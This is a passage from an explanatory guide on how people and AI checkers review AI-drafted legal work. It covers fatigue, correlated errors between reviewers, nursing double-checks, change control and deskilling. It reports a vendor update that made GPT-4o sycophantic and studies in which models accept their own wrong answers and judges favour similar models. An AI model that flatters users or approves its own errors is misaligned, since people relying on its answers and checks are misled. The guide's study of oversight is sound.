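Suppose the AI makes one serious error in 5% of summaries. Reviewers who have 100 hours to check 400 summaries and catch 70% of the errors miss 6. If the team starts producing 800 summaries and reviewers must check them in the same time, they have seven and a half minutes per summary instead of 15. If that lowers their catch rate to 50%, they miss 20 errors, more than three times as many.

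Two studies from 2026 suggest that such pressure is common. Hendrick describes research by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who followed about 200 employees at a technology company for eight months. AI made it easier to start tasks, so people took on more of them, worked on several at once and let work spread into their breaks. The study covers only one company, but following people over time is more informative than giving them a single questionnaire.

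The other study is a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 workers. Those who monitored AI closely at work reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with less demanding AI use. Among people who used AI at work, 14% reported what BCG calls "AI brain fry", mental exhaustion from using or overseeing AI. Those with brain fry also reported major errors 39% more often than others.

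This is weak evidence. BCG sells advice on adopting AI and benefits from the publicity that a memorable new condition brings. The workers rated their own fatigue and errors at a single point in time, so a badly run or overloaded workplace could have caused both. Vendors' surveys of the time their tools save deserve at least as much suspicion. Still, older research makes the fatigue believable. The National Academies cite a study in which people's reports of fatigue rose by 120% during a 40-minute watch, even though very little happened.

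Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes reviewers who have too much to evaluate from those who have too little to do. Overloaded reviewers need fewer drafts or fewer AI systems to supervise at once, while underloaded reviewers need more engaging work, such as doing some tasks without AI. A lawyer could have both problems, with a complicated memo in the morning and 30 nearly identical summaries in the afternoon. Cutting the summaries to ten would help with fatigue, but the lawyer might still miss the one wrong date if the last hundred dates were all correct.

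## Adding a second checker, human or AI

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss 9% (30% of 30%) only if one reviewer's miss has no bearing on whether the other misses the same error. Usually the second reviewer is more likely to miss an error that the first missed, so together they miss more than 9%. Engineers call the strength of this effect dependence.

Reviewers who work separately can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the errors in contract summaries are wrong dates, which each lawyer misses 10% of the time, and half are missing clauses, which each lawyer misses 50% of the time. Each lawyer then misses 30% of all errors. If their misses were independent, two lawyers would both miss 9%. But they both miss 1% of the wrong dates and 25% of the missing clauses, which is 13% of all errors.

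### Five levels of dependence

The nuclear industry puts numbers on dependence with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which comes from a 1983 handbook. If k is the probability that someone fails at a task considered by itself, THERP has five formulas for the probability of failure when the task before it has already failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five have the same form:

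P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. In effect, the second reviewer is certain to miss a share a of whatever the first one missed, and misses the rest at the usual rate. For reviewers who each miss 30% of errors, the formulas give these results:

| Dependence | a | Formula | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
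| Zero | 0 | k | 30% | 9% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 33.5% | 10% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 40% | 12% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 65% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 30% |

If a month's 400 summaries contain 20 serious errors, one lawyer checking them lets 6 through. Two lawyers whose misses are independent let through about 2, and two who strongly tend to miss the same errors let through about 4.

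The values of a are guesses. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a basis for them and that the handbook recommended revising them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to measure dependence in students operating a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, each based on 12 to 16 students and one or two double failures. The estimates are probably too high, since every pair had at least one double failure. The formulas are more useful for seeing how quickly dependence reduces the benefit of a second check than for predicting an office's results.

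### Double-checking in hospitals

The best evidence on second checks comes from nursing, because many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it. In an independent check, each nurse checks the drug, dose and other details separately. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something that could influence the result, such as the dose she calculated.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these, only 36 (1%) got an independent check, while 92.5% got a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. The required checks had no significant association with fewer errors, though a moderate benefit remains possible.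 Errors were less common when nurses double-checked voluntarily, but those nurses may have been more careful anyway.

Westbrook's group then tested what happens when nurses do check separately. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in 2026, had 82 nurses prepare medicines in simulations with planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent pairs caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been fully independent, the pairs would have caught about 89%. The pairs missed 22.3%, almost exactly what THERP's formula for high dependence predicts, even though the nurses had checked separately.

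Part of the shortfall came from social loafing, in which people try less hard at a task they share. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and they gained nothing overall from working in pairs. Working in pairs raised the share of errors that experienced nurses caught from 63% to 82.5%. The second check added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

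The benefit also depends on the kind of error. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* summarises a 2018 simulation in which double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a dosing error only from 9% to 33%. In a 2010 simulation, second nurses caught 80% of wrong-patient errors when their checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it didn't. Telling the second checker what to look for may therefore matter as much as adding one.

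*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say whether double-checking is more effective than single-checking. The newer trial suggests it can be, at least in a simulation where nurses have time to do it properly.

### What makes office reviewers dependent

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, describe causes that would be familiar in most offices. Nurses hurry, each relies on the other to be careful, and juniors hesitate to question seniors. In the legal team, dependence could come from:

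- A shared draft: two lawyers read the same summary, and neither thinks of the clause it leaves out. The second could start from the contract.
- A visible approval: the second lawyer sees a colleague's initials and reads faster. The team could hide the first verdict until the second lawyer has recorded one.
- Seniority: a trainee finds a mistake in something a partner has approved and assumes the partner had a reason. The trainee could check first.
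- A deadline: both lawyers rush because the manager wants the memo by five o'clock. The team could reserve time for the second check when it agrees the deadline.

Hiding the first verdict has some experimental support. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for rare targets. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors had. When they couldn't see the marks, Cymek found no sign of reduced effort. But the inspectors who saw the marks found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and pairs did better than people working alone whether or not the marks were visible. Seeing the first verdict therefore reduces effort more reliably than it reduces accuracy. Cymek also cites an experiment in which people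 checking documents spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague had reviewed the text.

### AI checkers and common-cause failure

A common-cause failure happens when one event disables several parts that are supposed to back each other up, such as a flood that stops both a pump and its spare. An AI checker can fail in the same way as the AI that wrote the draft. If both misread an unusual contract clause, the checker will approve the wrong renewal date.

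Suppose 60% of the errors in a draft come from blind spots that the drafting model shares with the checking model. The checker misses all of those errors and 20% of the rest, so it misses 68% overall (60% + 40% × 20%). Of 20 errors, it catches about 6, compared with 16 if its mistakes were unrelated to the drafter's. Adding a second copy of the checker barely helps, since the two together still miss at least 61.6%, and no number of copies can bring the miss rate below 60%.

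Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how much repeated checks reduce errors. Errors that survive the first check are the hardest for the checker to detect, so each further check catches a smaller share of what remains. In one example, half of the answers are wrong, each check misses 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two checks is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as many.

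Extra checks can even make results worse, because checkers also reject correct work. If some wrong answers pass nearly every check, while few correct answers pass them all, a long series of checks will remove correct answers faster than wrong ones. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but cites a 2025 study of 14 open models. The models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Han advises changing the type of model or the source of evidence instead of adding checks.

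### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Pairs from the same company agreed on errors only two to seven percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, so choosing a second AI checker from a different company may not help much.

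Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

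This measure is 0 for models that agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 for models that always agree. By this measure too, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

Research from 2026 points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

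k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main test φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The sentences were sometimes ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

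Legal questions give a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

#### Agreement is not a miss rate

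The legal team can't work out from these percentages how many errors an AI checker will miss. Kim and colleagues' 60% applies only when both models are wrong. For example, a draft might contain 100 errors, and a second model might answer the same questions without seeing the draft. If the second model is also wrong on 30 of those 100 and repeats the draft's mistake in 60% of those cases, it misses 18 errors. If it is wrong on 80, with the same 60% agreement, it misses 48. A checker that reads the draft could do better or worse, because it might notice a mistake it would have made itself or accept one it would have avoided.

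High agreement can also mean that neither checker is doing anything. As Jarmak points out, two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a claim as true. Depending on the dataset, 5% to 18% of the claims that two models' probes both accepted were false. That share can be low even when the models miss many false claims, because it also depends on how many claims were false to begin with. If 10% of claims are false and both models accept half of those and every true claim, only about 5% of the accepted claims are false. A detector could also rank the accepted claims by risk, and 31% to 48% of the tenth it ranked riskiest were false. A team with access to the models' internals could send those claims to a person first.

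### Models checking their own work

Asking the drafting model to check its own work is convenient but probably the weakest form of AI review. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own rather than another model's, even though it wasn't told who had written it.

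When a model answered again without seeing its wrong answer, it still made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. The most successful method was to identify a detail that distinguished the answer from an alternative, have the model look for that detail without seeing either answer, and then decide which answer the observation supported. It accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the next-best method.

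These were small open models working with images, so their error rates are a poor guide to how well today's best models check contracts. But the method is easy to copy. Asking a checker "What is the last date for giving notice under clause 14?" probably works better than asking "Is this summary correct?"

Using another model as the judge reduces this favouritism but does not remove it. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a model from Meta 67% correct. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Meta model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

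### What AI review catches that people miss

Direct comparisons of people and AI checking the same professional work are scarce. Anthropic's coding experiment is one of the closest. Its automatic checker caught far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did, and in a separate test it rarely blocked harmless actions. But spotting a dangerous command is a different task from noticing that a summary omits a clause.

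False alarms can be much more common elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI verifiers, reports one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In a test that used artificially corrupted answers, another accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

At the first verifier's rates, a check of 400 summaries containing 20 errors would find 13 of the errors and flag 62 correct summaries. At the second verifier's rates, the check would find nearly all 20 but flag 149 correct summaries. At fifteen minutes per summary, lawyers would need about 19 hours to investigate the first verifier's flags and 42 hours for the second's, compared with 100 hours to check everything. The rates for contracts would differ, so the team should measure both with seeded errors before deciding.

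### An order of checks

The cheapest and most predictable checks should come first. Jarmak recommends giving each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, likewise rank formal verifiers, such as those that check mathematical proofs, above executable tests, and put a model's opinion near the bottom. For contract summaries, a sensible order is:

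1. Deterministic tests, which give the same result every time. A program confirms that all 13 items are present, that the quotations appear in the contract and that the dates are possible.
2. A differently built model with access to the contract. It answers narrow questions without seeing the summary, and a program compares its answers with the draft. Access to the contract probably matters more than the choice of supplier, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.
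3. A lawyer who compares the summary with the contract before seeing what the program or the model found. The lawyer records any errors, then opens the other results and investigates the differences.

The lawyer will probably catch less than the usual 70% of the remaining errors, because the earlier checks have removed many of the easy ones. If lawyers check only some of the summaries, the team can mix those the model flagged with a random sample of the others, without revealing which are which. Otherwise, the lawyers would know that the model had flagged every summary they received.

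### When a second check isn't worth it

A second check can catch only what the first one missed. If 5% of summaries contain a serious error, the first lawyer misses 30% of those, and each error that gets through costs $1,000, missed errors cost an average of $15 per summary. A second lawyer who spends fifteen minutes on each summary costs $25, so the check loses money even if that lawyer catches everything. If the second lawyer often misses the same errors as the first and catches only 35% of what remains, the check saves $5.25 per summary. It would then pay for itself only if each error that got through cost more than about $4,800. At $1,000 per error, raising the first lawyer's catch rate from 70% to 80% would save $5 per summary, almost as much as adding the second lawyer.

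An AI check can be worthwhile even when a second lawyer isn't. If it catches a third of what the first lawyer missed, it saves $5 per summary. If it also flags 16% of correct summaries and a lawyer can dismiss each false alarm in five minutes, the false alarms cost about $1.30 per summary. If each takes fifteen minutes, they cost nearly $4 per summary, which is most of the saving.

Some hospitals are reconsidering second checks for similar reasons. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that nurses should decide when a dose needs a second check. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months, though a study of that size could miss a small increase in rare harms. The NIHR, which funds health research in Britain, is supporting a five-year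 programme to develop and test a safe way for nurses to check medicines alone (NIHR, 2025).

The weekly memo is a better candidate for a second lawyer, but only for the 14 claims that could change the advice. Each has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $20,000. If the first lawyer misses 30% of errors and the second tends to miss the same ones, a second check of these claims saves about $590 on average and costs $350, at fifteen minutes per claim. Checking the 14 background claims again would save less than $6.

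## Maintaining the system and the skill to check it

The legal team's plans for checking rely on estimates, such as a 5% error rate for the AI and a 70% catch rate for the lawyers. Either rate can change without anyone intending it. The team therefore has to keep the system as accurate, and the lawyers as good at finding its errors, as they were when the team measured them.

Engineers distinguish three kinds of maintenance. Corrective maintenance repairs something after it fails. Preventive maintenance follows a schedule, as when a garage changes a car's oil every year whether or not the engine has a problem. Condition-based maintenance starts when a measurement suggests trouble, such as rising vibration in a pump. All three have equivalents in the legal team's work:

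| Maintenance | For the AI system | For the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Rewrite an instruction that caused an error | Go through an error that everyone missed |
| Preventive | Review the instructions and source files every quarter | Practise on a schedule |
| Condition-based | Investigate when the control chart signals a change | Practise more when the catch rate for seeded errors falls |

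The system around a language model can deteriorate even though the model itself doesn't wear out. Staff add a line to the instructions after each mistake, until some of the lines conflict. The company adopts new standard terms but leaves the old ones in the system's folder. A team that tested its AI on software licences may later use it for leases.

Scheduled reviews suit source files, which go out of date fairly predictably. Vendors can change their systems at any time, so the team will often have to rely on measurements to notice a change. Corrective maintenance is enough only where errors do little harm, because it starts after an error has happened.

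### When the vendor's changes make things worse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began a full rollback to the old version, which took about a day.

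OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. That weekend, a manager who hoped to get out of a contract might have received a memo agreeing that the company could do so, with no sign that the model had changed.

The quality of a model's answers can also drop when the model itself hasn't changed. In August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for Claude to servers set up for much longer documents. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third appeared after engineers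 removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem behind it, when the workaround had in fact been hiding a deeper problem.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

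Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long waits. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so the agent lost track of why it had done things. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.
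- On 16 April, it told the agent to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

The vendors chose which incidents to publish, so their accounts can't show how often such incidents happen, but a vendor can clearly test a change, find nothing wrong and still make the product worse. Vendors are also unlikely to have tested their changes on the legal team's contracts.

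### Change control

Change control is the rule that no change to a system takes effect until someone has assessed, tested and approved it. The chemical industry learned through accidents that it needed this rule. In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that no qualified engineer had properly designed. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people.

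The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for managing change. Before making a change, a company must consider the technical reasons for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. The company must also inform and train the affected workers before starting up. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the same specification as the old one.

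A new version of a model under the same name may look like a replacement in kind, but the GPT-4o update shows why a team shouldn't treat it as one. Suppose a vendor offers the legal team a newer model for its contract summaries. A procedure based on OSHA's rule might have seven steps:

1. Inventory: list the model and its version, the settings, the instructions, the source folders and the programs that check quotations and dates.
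2. Owner: name one person who is responsible for changes, and a deputy.
3. Request: write down what will change, why, and whether the change is temporary.
4. Regression set: rerun a fixed collection of past tasks with known good answers.
5. Trial: for a week, have both models summarise every new contract, while colleagues rely only on the old model's summaries.
6. Approval: have someone other than the person who asked for the change compare the results and accept or refuse it.
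7. Way back: keep the old instructions and access to the old model, and record which version wrote each summary so that the team can find and recheck them.

Not every edit needs the full procedure, but even a small one needs some testing, since the instruction that Anthropic removed was only two sentences long. The team can rerun the regression set automatically after any edit and keep the week's trial for new models and major rewrites. It also needs an emergency rule that lets the legal team's owner withdraw a bad version at once and do the paperwork afterwards. OpenAI acted with similar urgency when it changed ChatGPT's instructions late on Sunday night to limit the harm, before it had restored the old model.

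Changing one thing at a time makes problems easier to trace. Anthropic's three changes in 2026 affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The team also has to test the final combination of changes, because OpenAI's update combined several that had each looked beneficial separately.

Regulated industries have less developed controls for agents than for ordinary software. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared the rules and standards that apply to AI in drug development. These were broadly consistent on change control and supplier supervision, but set no minimum requirements for controlling changes to an agent's orchestration, the way it coordinates its steps and tools. Such changes can alter an agent's behaviour even when its model stays the same. Under the framework that Burugupalli and colleagues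 propose, teams decide in advance which events will require a fresh validation. They applied it to four kinds of work, but have not yet tested whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions with it.

### Testing a change on 200 past tasks

For its regression set, the legal team picks 200 past contracts at random and has lawyers establish the right answers. The current model gets 190 summaries right and 10 wrong. The new model gets 2 of those 10 right but gets 8 others wrong that the current model got right, so it has 16 wrong in total.

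McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 190 contracts on which the two models did equally well or badly and looks only at the 10 where the result changed. If the new model were no better or worse, each of those 10 would be as likely to be a new success as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The probability of two or fewer new successes is

(1 + 10 + 45)/2¹⁰ = 5.5%

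The test doubles this figure because an equally lopsided result in the new model's favour would have been just as surprising. This gives p = 0.11, so the result could plausibly be due to chance.

With 12 new failures and 2 new successes, the same calculation gives 2 × (1 + 14 + 91)/2¹⁴, or p = 0.013, so the new model is probably worse. Comparing the models contract by contract is more sensitive than comparing only their totals, 10 wrong and 20 wrong out of 200, which would give a p-value of about 0.06.

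A p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the new model is safe. Six more errors in 200 summaries would mean 12 more a month in 400, and lawyers would miss about 4 of those even if they checked everything. The test is also weak. If a new model broke 5% of summaries and repaired 2%, a test on 200 would give a p-value under 0.05 only about a quarter of the time. If the new model's only advantage is a slightly lower price, 8 summaries broken against 2 repaired is reason enough to refuse it. If the vendor is about to withdraw the old model, the team should test more contracts.

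The team should also read the eight failures. If six involve amendments, the new model may need a clearer instruction about them, and the team can repeat the test after adding one. The team can also keep a separate list of perhaps 20 difficult contracts, with missing pages or conflicting clauses, that any new version must get right.

Two other problems can make the results misleading. Because a model's answers vary, some results will change even if nothing else does, and the team can run the old model twice to see how many. Also, if staff keep editing the instructions until the set passes, the instructions may work only on those 200 contracts. The team can guard against this by testing the instructions on another 50 contracts that the person writing them never sees.

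### When there is no fixed version

Some vendors let customers keep using a fixed version of a model for a time and choose when to switch. This is useful, but the 2025 server faults show that even an unchanged model can behave differently. A team that uses less of the vendor's software around the model is exposed to fewer changes. In the 2026 incident, the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and customers who sent their own instructions directly to the models were unaffected.

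A team whose vendor offers no fixed version can test for changes it can't prevent. It might choose 20 contracts that the system almost always summarises correctly, run them every morning, and hold the day's summaries if two or more fail. If each contract normally fails 1% of the time, the team can expect a false alarm about once every three months. If a change raises the failure rate to 15%, the test has an 82% chance of catching it on the first morning. If the rate rises only to 5%, the chance is 26% each day. The test is therefore good for detecting breakdowns, but the weekly samples and control chart are better for detecting slow declines.

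A daily set of 20 tests could also have missed the 2025 routing fault. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, the tests would have included an affected request on only about one day in seven, and even then the answer might have looked fine.

The team can also prepare for a bad change by asking for a contract term that requires the vendor to give notice of model changes, and by running a second vendor's model through the regression set so that it has an approved replacement. Reading the release notes is sensible, though OpenAI admits that its notes on the GPT-4o update had too little information. Going back to writing summaries by hand would take 400 hours a month, so the team should decide beforehand which contracts to summarize first.

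### From a correction to a repair

A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm. American pilots have reported such events confidentially to NASA since 1976, so that their reports don't go straight to the regulator that could penalise them. Offices have at least as much to learn from near misses. If a legal team's AI makes 20 serious errors a month and lawyers catch 14, the team can study those 14, but nobody may ever hear about the other 6.

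Most of those 14 lessons are lost if the lawyer corrects the date without reporting the error. A report should take less than a minute to write and should include the contract, what the AI wrote, the right answer, and how the lawyer noticed the error. Software can add the model's version and the date. Managers shouldn't use these reports to judge the people who file them, because people will soon file fewer if they do.

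Someone then has to decide what to do with each report. For example, a summary might give a notice period of 60 days although an amendment had changed it to 90.

- The contract goes into the regression tests, so that any later version that makes the same mistake fails.
- If the AI has made similar mistakes with several contracts, the owner changes the instructions, for example by telling the AI to list every amendment before it gives any dates.
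- If one lawyer missed the mistake and a second caught it, or if it escaped altogether, the summary becomes a training case for reviewers.

The order matters because adding an instruction can do harm. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy can fall as requirements accumulate, so the team should usually respond to a single odd mistake with a test rather than a new instruction. The team should also remove instructions that no longer help. Anthropic removes one line at a time and reruns its tests, which is how it measured the harm from the word limits.

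The team should report faults outside its control to the vendor. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the problems. A report with a contract, a date and two different answers would be much easier to investigate than a general complaint that the summaries seem worse lately.

### Do experienced people lose their skill?

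Reviewers also need to maintain their skills. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people lose skills that automation gives them no chance to practise. The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

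*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres where doctors began using AI in late 2021, on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

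This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for everything. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

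In the study's later period, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. The AI may have only partly made up for the doctors' lost attention, or something else may have reduced detection both with and without the AI. After adjustment, the difference from the earlier period could be due to chance.

When *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature, this was the only study it found with direct evidence of deskilling. The nearest thing to a replication did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5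 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

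The studies also addressed different questions, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would not reassure the legal team much, because it has no plans to give up its AI, which puts its lawyers closer to the position of the Polish doctors.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori later called their own study hypothesis-generating, which is a fair description. It gives a team good reason to measure its reviewers' unaided skill, but it doesn't show how much of that skill they will lose.

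### Do beginners ever gain it?

An experienced lawyer can lose skills, but a trainee who starts by checking AI drafts may never acquire them. The evidence on learning is stronger than the evidence on skill loss because researchers have run randomised experiments on learning.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports an experiment in which 52 programmers were asked to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of Python tools none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, although 4.15 is 15% of 27. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time either.

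The largest gap was on debugging, the skill of finding and diagnosing errors in code, which supervisors of AI-written code need most. The likely reason is that participants without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for those using AI, and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison of question types, so it is less certain than the overall result.

They also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

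| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked one or two questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

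The table suggests that people can use AI and still learn, provided they try to understand the answer. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the two people who asked questions afterwards may have been more curious and might have scored well with any method.

The experiment lasted about an hour and measured what people remembered right afterward. It used GPT-4o in a chat window, which is much less capable than current coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents leave less for the person to do. That seems likely, but they did not test it.

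*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 55 programming students that supports the main result. Students with AI scored 89% on a coding task, compared with 69% for those without it, but they scored lower on a quiz about the work, 41% compared with 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the AI group had learned less initially and did not forget any faster.

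The pattern extends beyond programming. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 667 people to practise fractions with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant did worse and gave up sooner once it was removed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI.

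The same review describes a trial with a very different result, in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. These participants did the task themselves and the AI commented on it, whereas the students could have the AI do the task for them. This difference probably matters more than whether a trainee uses AI at all.

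### Ways to keep reviewers in practice

Pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot, and the World Economic Forum's article argues that employers should require similar practice without AI from knowledge workers. It raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. Nobody has measured how quickly that skill fades, but there are three obvious remedies for its loss.

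The first is scheduled unaided work. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend periods with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. Without AI, each of the legal team's four lawyers could write two summaries a month, and the team could write one memo a quarter. This exercises the whole skill, including deciding what belongs in the document. It also needs some enforcement, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25% did so even after explicit warnings.

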